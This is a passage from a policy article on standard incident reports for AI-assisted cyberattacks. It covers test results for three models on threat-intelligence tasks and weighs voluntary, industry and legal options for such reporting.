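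The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 four tasks. They ran each test three times and kept only answers that appeared at least twice.

| Task | Material | Results for the three models |
|---|---|---|
| Find indicators | 45 reports on malware's behaviour, with 1,472 indicators | found 25% to 31% of them; 22% to 49% of what they reported was wrong |
| Name ATT&CK techniques | the same reports, with 254 techniques | found 73% to 89% of them; 28% to 41% of those they named were wrong |
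| Redact a report | four incident reports with 92 planted identifying details | missed 0 to 3 with privacy as the priority, 3 to 10 with usefulness as the priority |
| Write a STIX file | findings from four replayed attacks | every file was valid; 29% to 48% of the links were wrong |

The models missed so many indicators partly because they selected changes that looked suspicious, which left out malicious changes in ordinary folders. A simple rule that listed everything the malware had created or changed caught every indicator, but 59% of its list was harmless.

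The wrong links are more worrying for a common record, because a file that contains them can still pass every format check. In the water company's case, a wrong link could lead readers to blame the rival's model for malware it didn't write. An analyst would need to check every link against the evidence.

In the redaction test, the models had to distinguish the victim's details from the attacker's, which can look the same. With privacy as the priority, GPT-5.5 removed 50 harmless details, about a third of its redactions. Some details are both sensitive and useful, such as an internal address that shows the attacker's route through the network. Vasan and colleagues conclude that organisations need clear policies on such details more than they need better models. Deciding in advance which fields go into each release would be part of such a policy.

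A victim that sends an unredacted report to an AI company for redaction reveals to that company what it wanted to hide. It could instead run an open-weight model on its own machines, such as GLM 5.2, which did about as well at redaction as the other two models. The four experiments together cost between $75 and $207 per model at list prices, so the analyst's time would probably cost more.

### Six objections

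**The work may be too much for small firms.** Longpre and colleagues expect large organisations to find it easier to connect machine-readable reports to their systems. A free web form that produces the STIX file would remove most of this advantage, but staff would still have to investigate each case and write the record. If each record takes four hours, a firm with five cases a year would need 20 hours, and one with 200 cases would need 800, or about five months of one person's time. A firm with many cases could write full records for those with a confirmed victim and report only the number of other cases.

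**The record could be used in court.** If the water company's customers sue, their lawyers could look up when the developer noticed the attack and when it first warned anyone. The developer's lawyers may therefore advise it to leave those dates out. The 2015 sharing law, even if Congress renews it, would protect only part of a case record. Lawmakers could protect records that companies file in good faith, though this might deprive victims of evidence they need.

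A company could fill the record with "unknown" and "withheld" and still claim to follow the standard, so it should have to publish how often it uses each answer. An outside reviewer could also compare a few randomly chosen records with the underlying conversations. Without such checks, the record would make reports easier to compare but not necessarily more accurate.

The public release leaves out the prompts and code that would help attackers most. A central database of restricted releases would be more dangerous, because anyone who broke into it could see which attacks investigators had noticed. Companies could avoid creating one by sending records directly to recipients, as FLARE-AI does with flaw reports.

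Voluntary reporting puts the most open companies at a disadvantage. If one developer publishes 40 cases and an equally large rival publishes none, many readers will conclude that hackers prefer the first developer's model, although the rival may not have looked for any cases. The comparison would be fairer if the rival also had to file a report, even one stating only that its two investigators had found no cases.

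Anyone who finds a case can report it using the record. This matters for open-weight models, whose developers can't report prompts they never receive. The Mexican break-in came to light because Gambit Security, an outside company, was testing new ways to hunt for threats, VentureBeat reported. Those attackers used commercial models. A company that found an open-weight model on a hacked server could use the same record, but it might have to write "unknown" for much of the model's role.

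### A voluntary standard, an industry body or a law

| Objection | Voluntary standard | Industry body | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to small firms | they can opt out | members can share tools and staff | highest, unless small firms are exempt |
| Legal exposure | no new protection | agreements can protect members from one another, but not from victims | can protect good-faith records, but can also add fines |
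| Box-ticking | nobody has to check | members may be reluctant to criticise one another | a regulator can audit records |
| Help to attackers | each company controls its own releases | the body can vet recipients | a government database could become a target |
| Punishing openness | worst, because rivals can stay silent | fairer, but only among members | fairest, if every large developer must report |
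| Open-weight models | anyone can file a record | non-members' models may be left out | can cover companies that host the models |

A voluntary standard would be the quickest to start, and companies could test the fields on a few past cases before anyone made them compulsory. The Frontier Model Forum could run it, since its members already have an agreement for sharing information. But many records would be about those same members, so outsiders should help write the rules. MITRE formed an independent advisory council for ATT&CK in February, which is a possible precedent (MITRE, 2026).

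A law would be most useful for requiring the information that companies have the least incentive to volunteer, such as how many operations they found and how long they took to warn victims. It should leave the report's technical fields to a body that can update them quickly, because a legislature would struggle to keep up with changes like ATT&CK's two major releases between April and October 2026.
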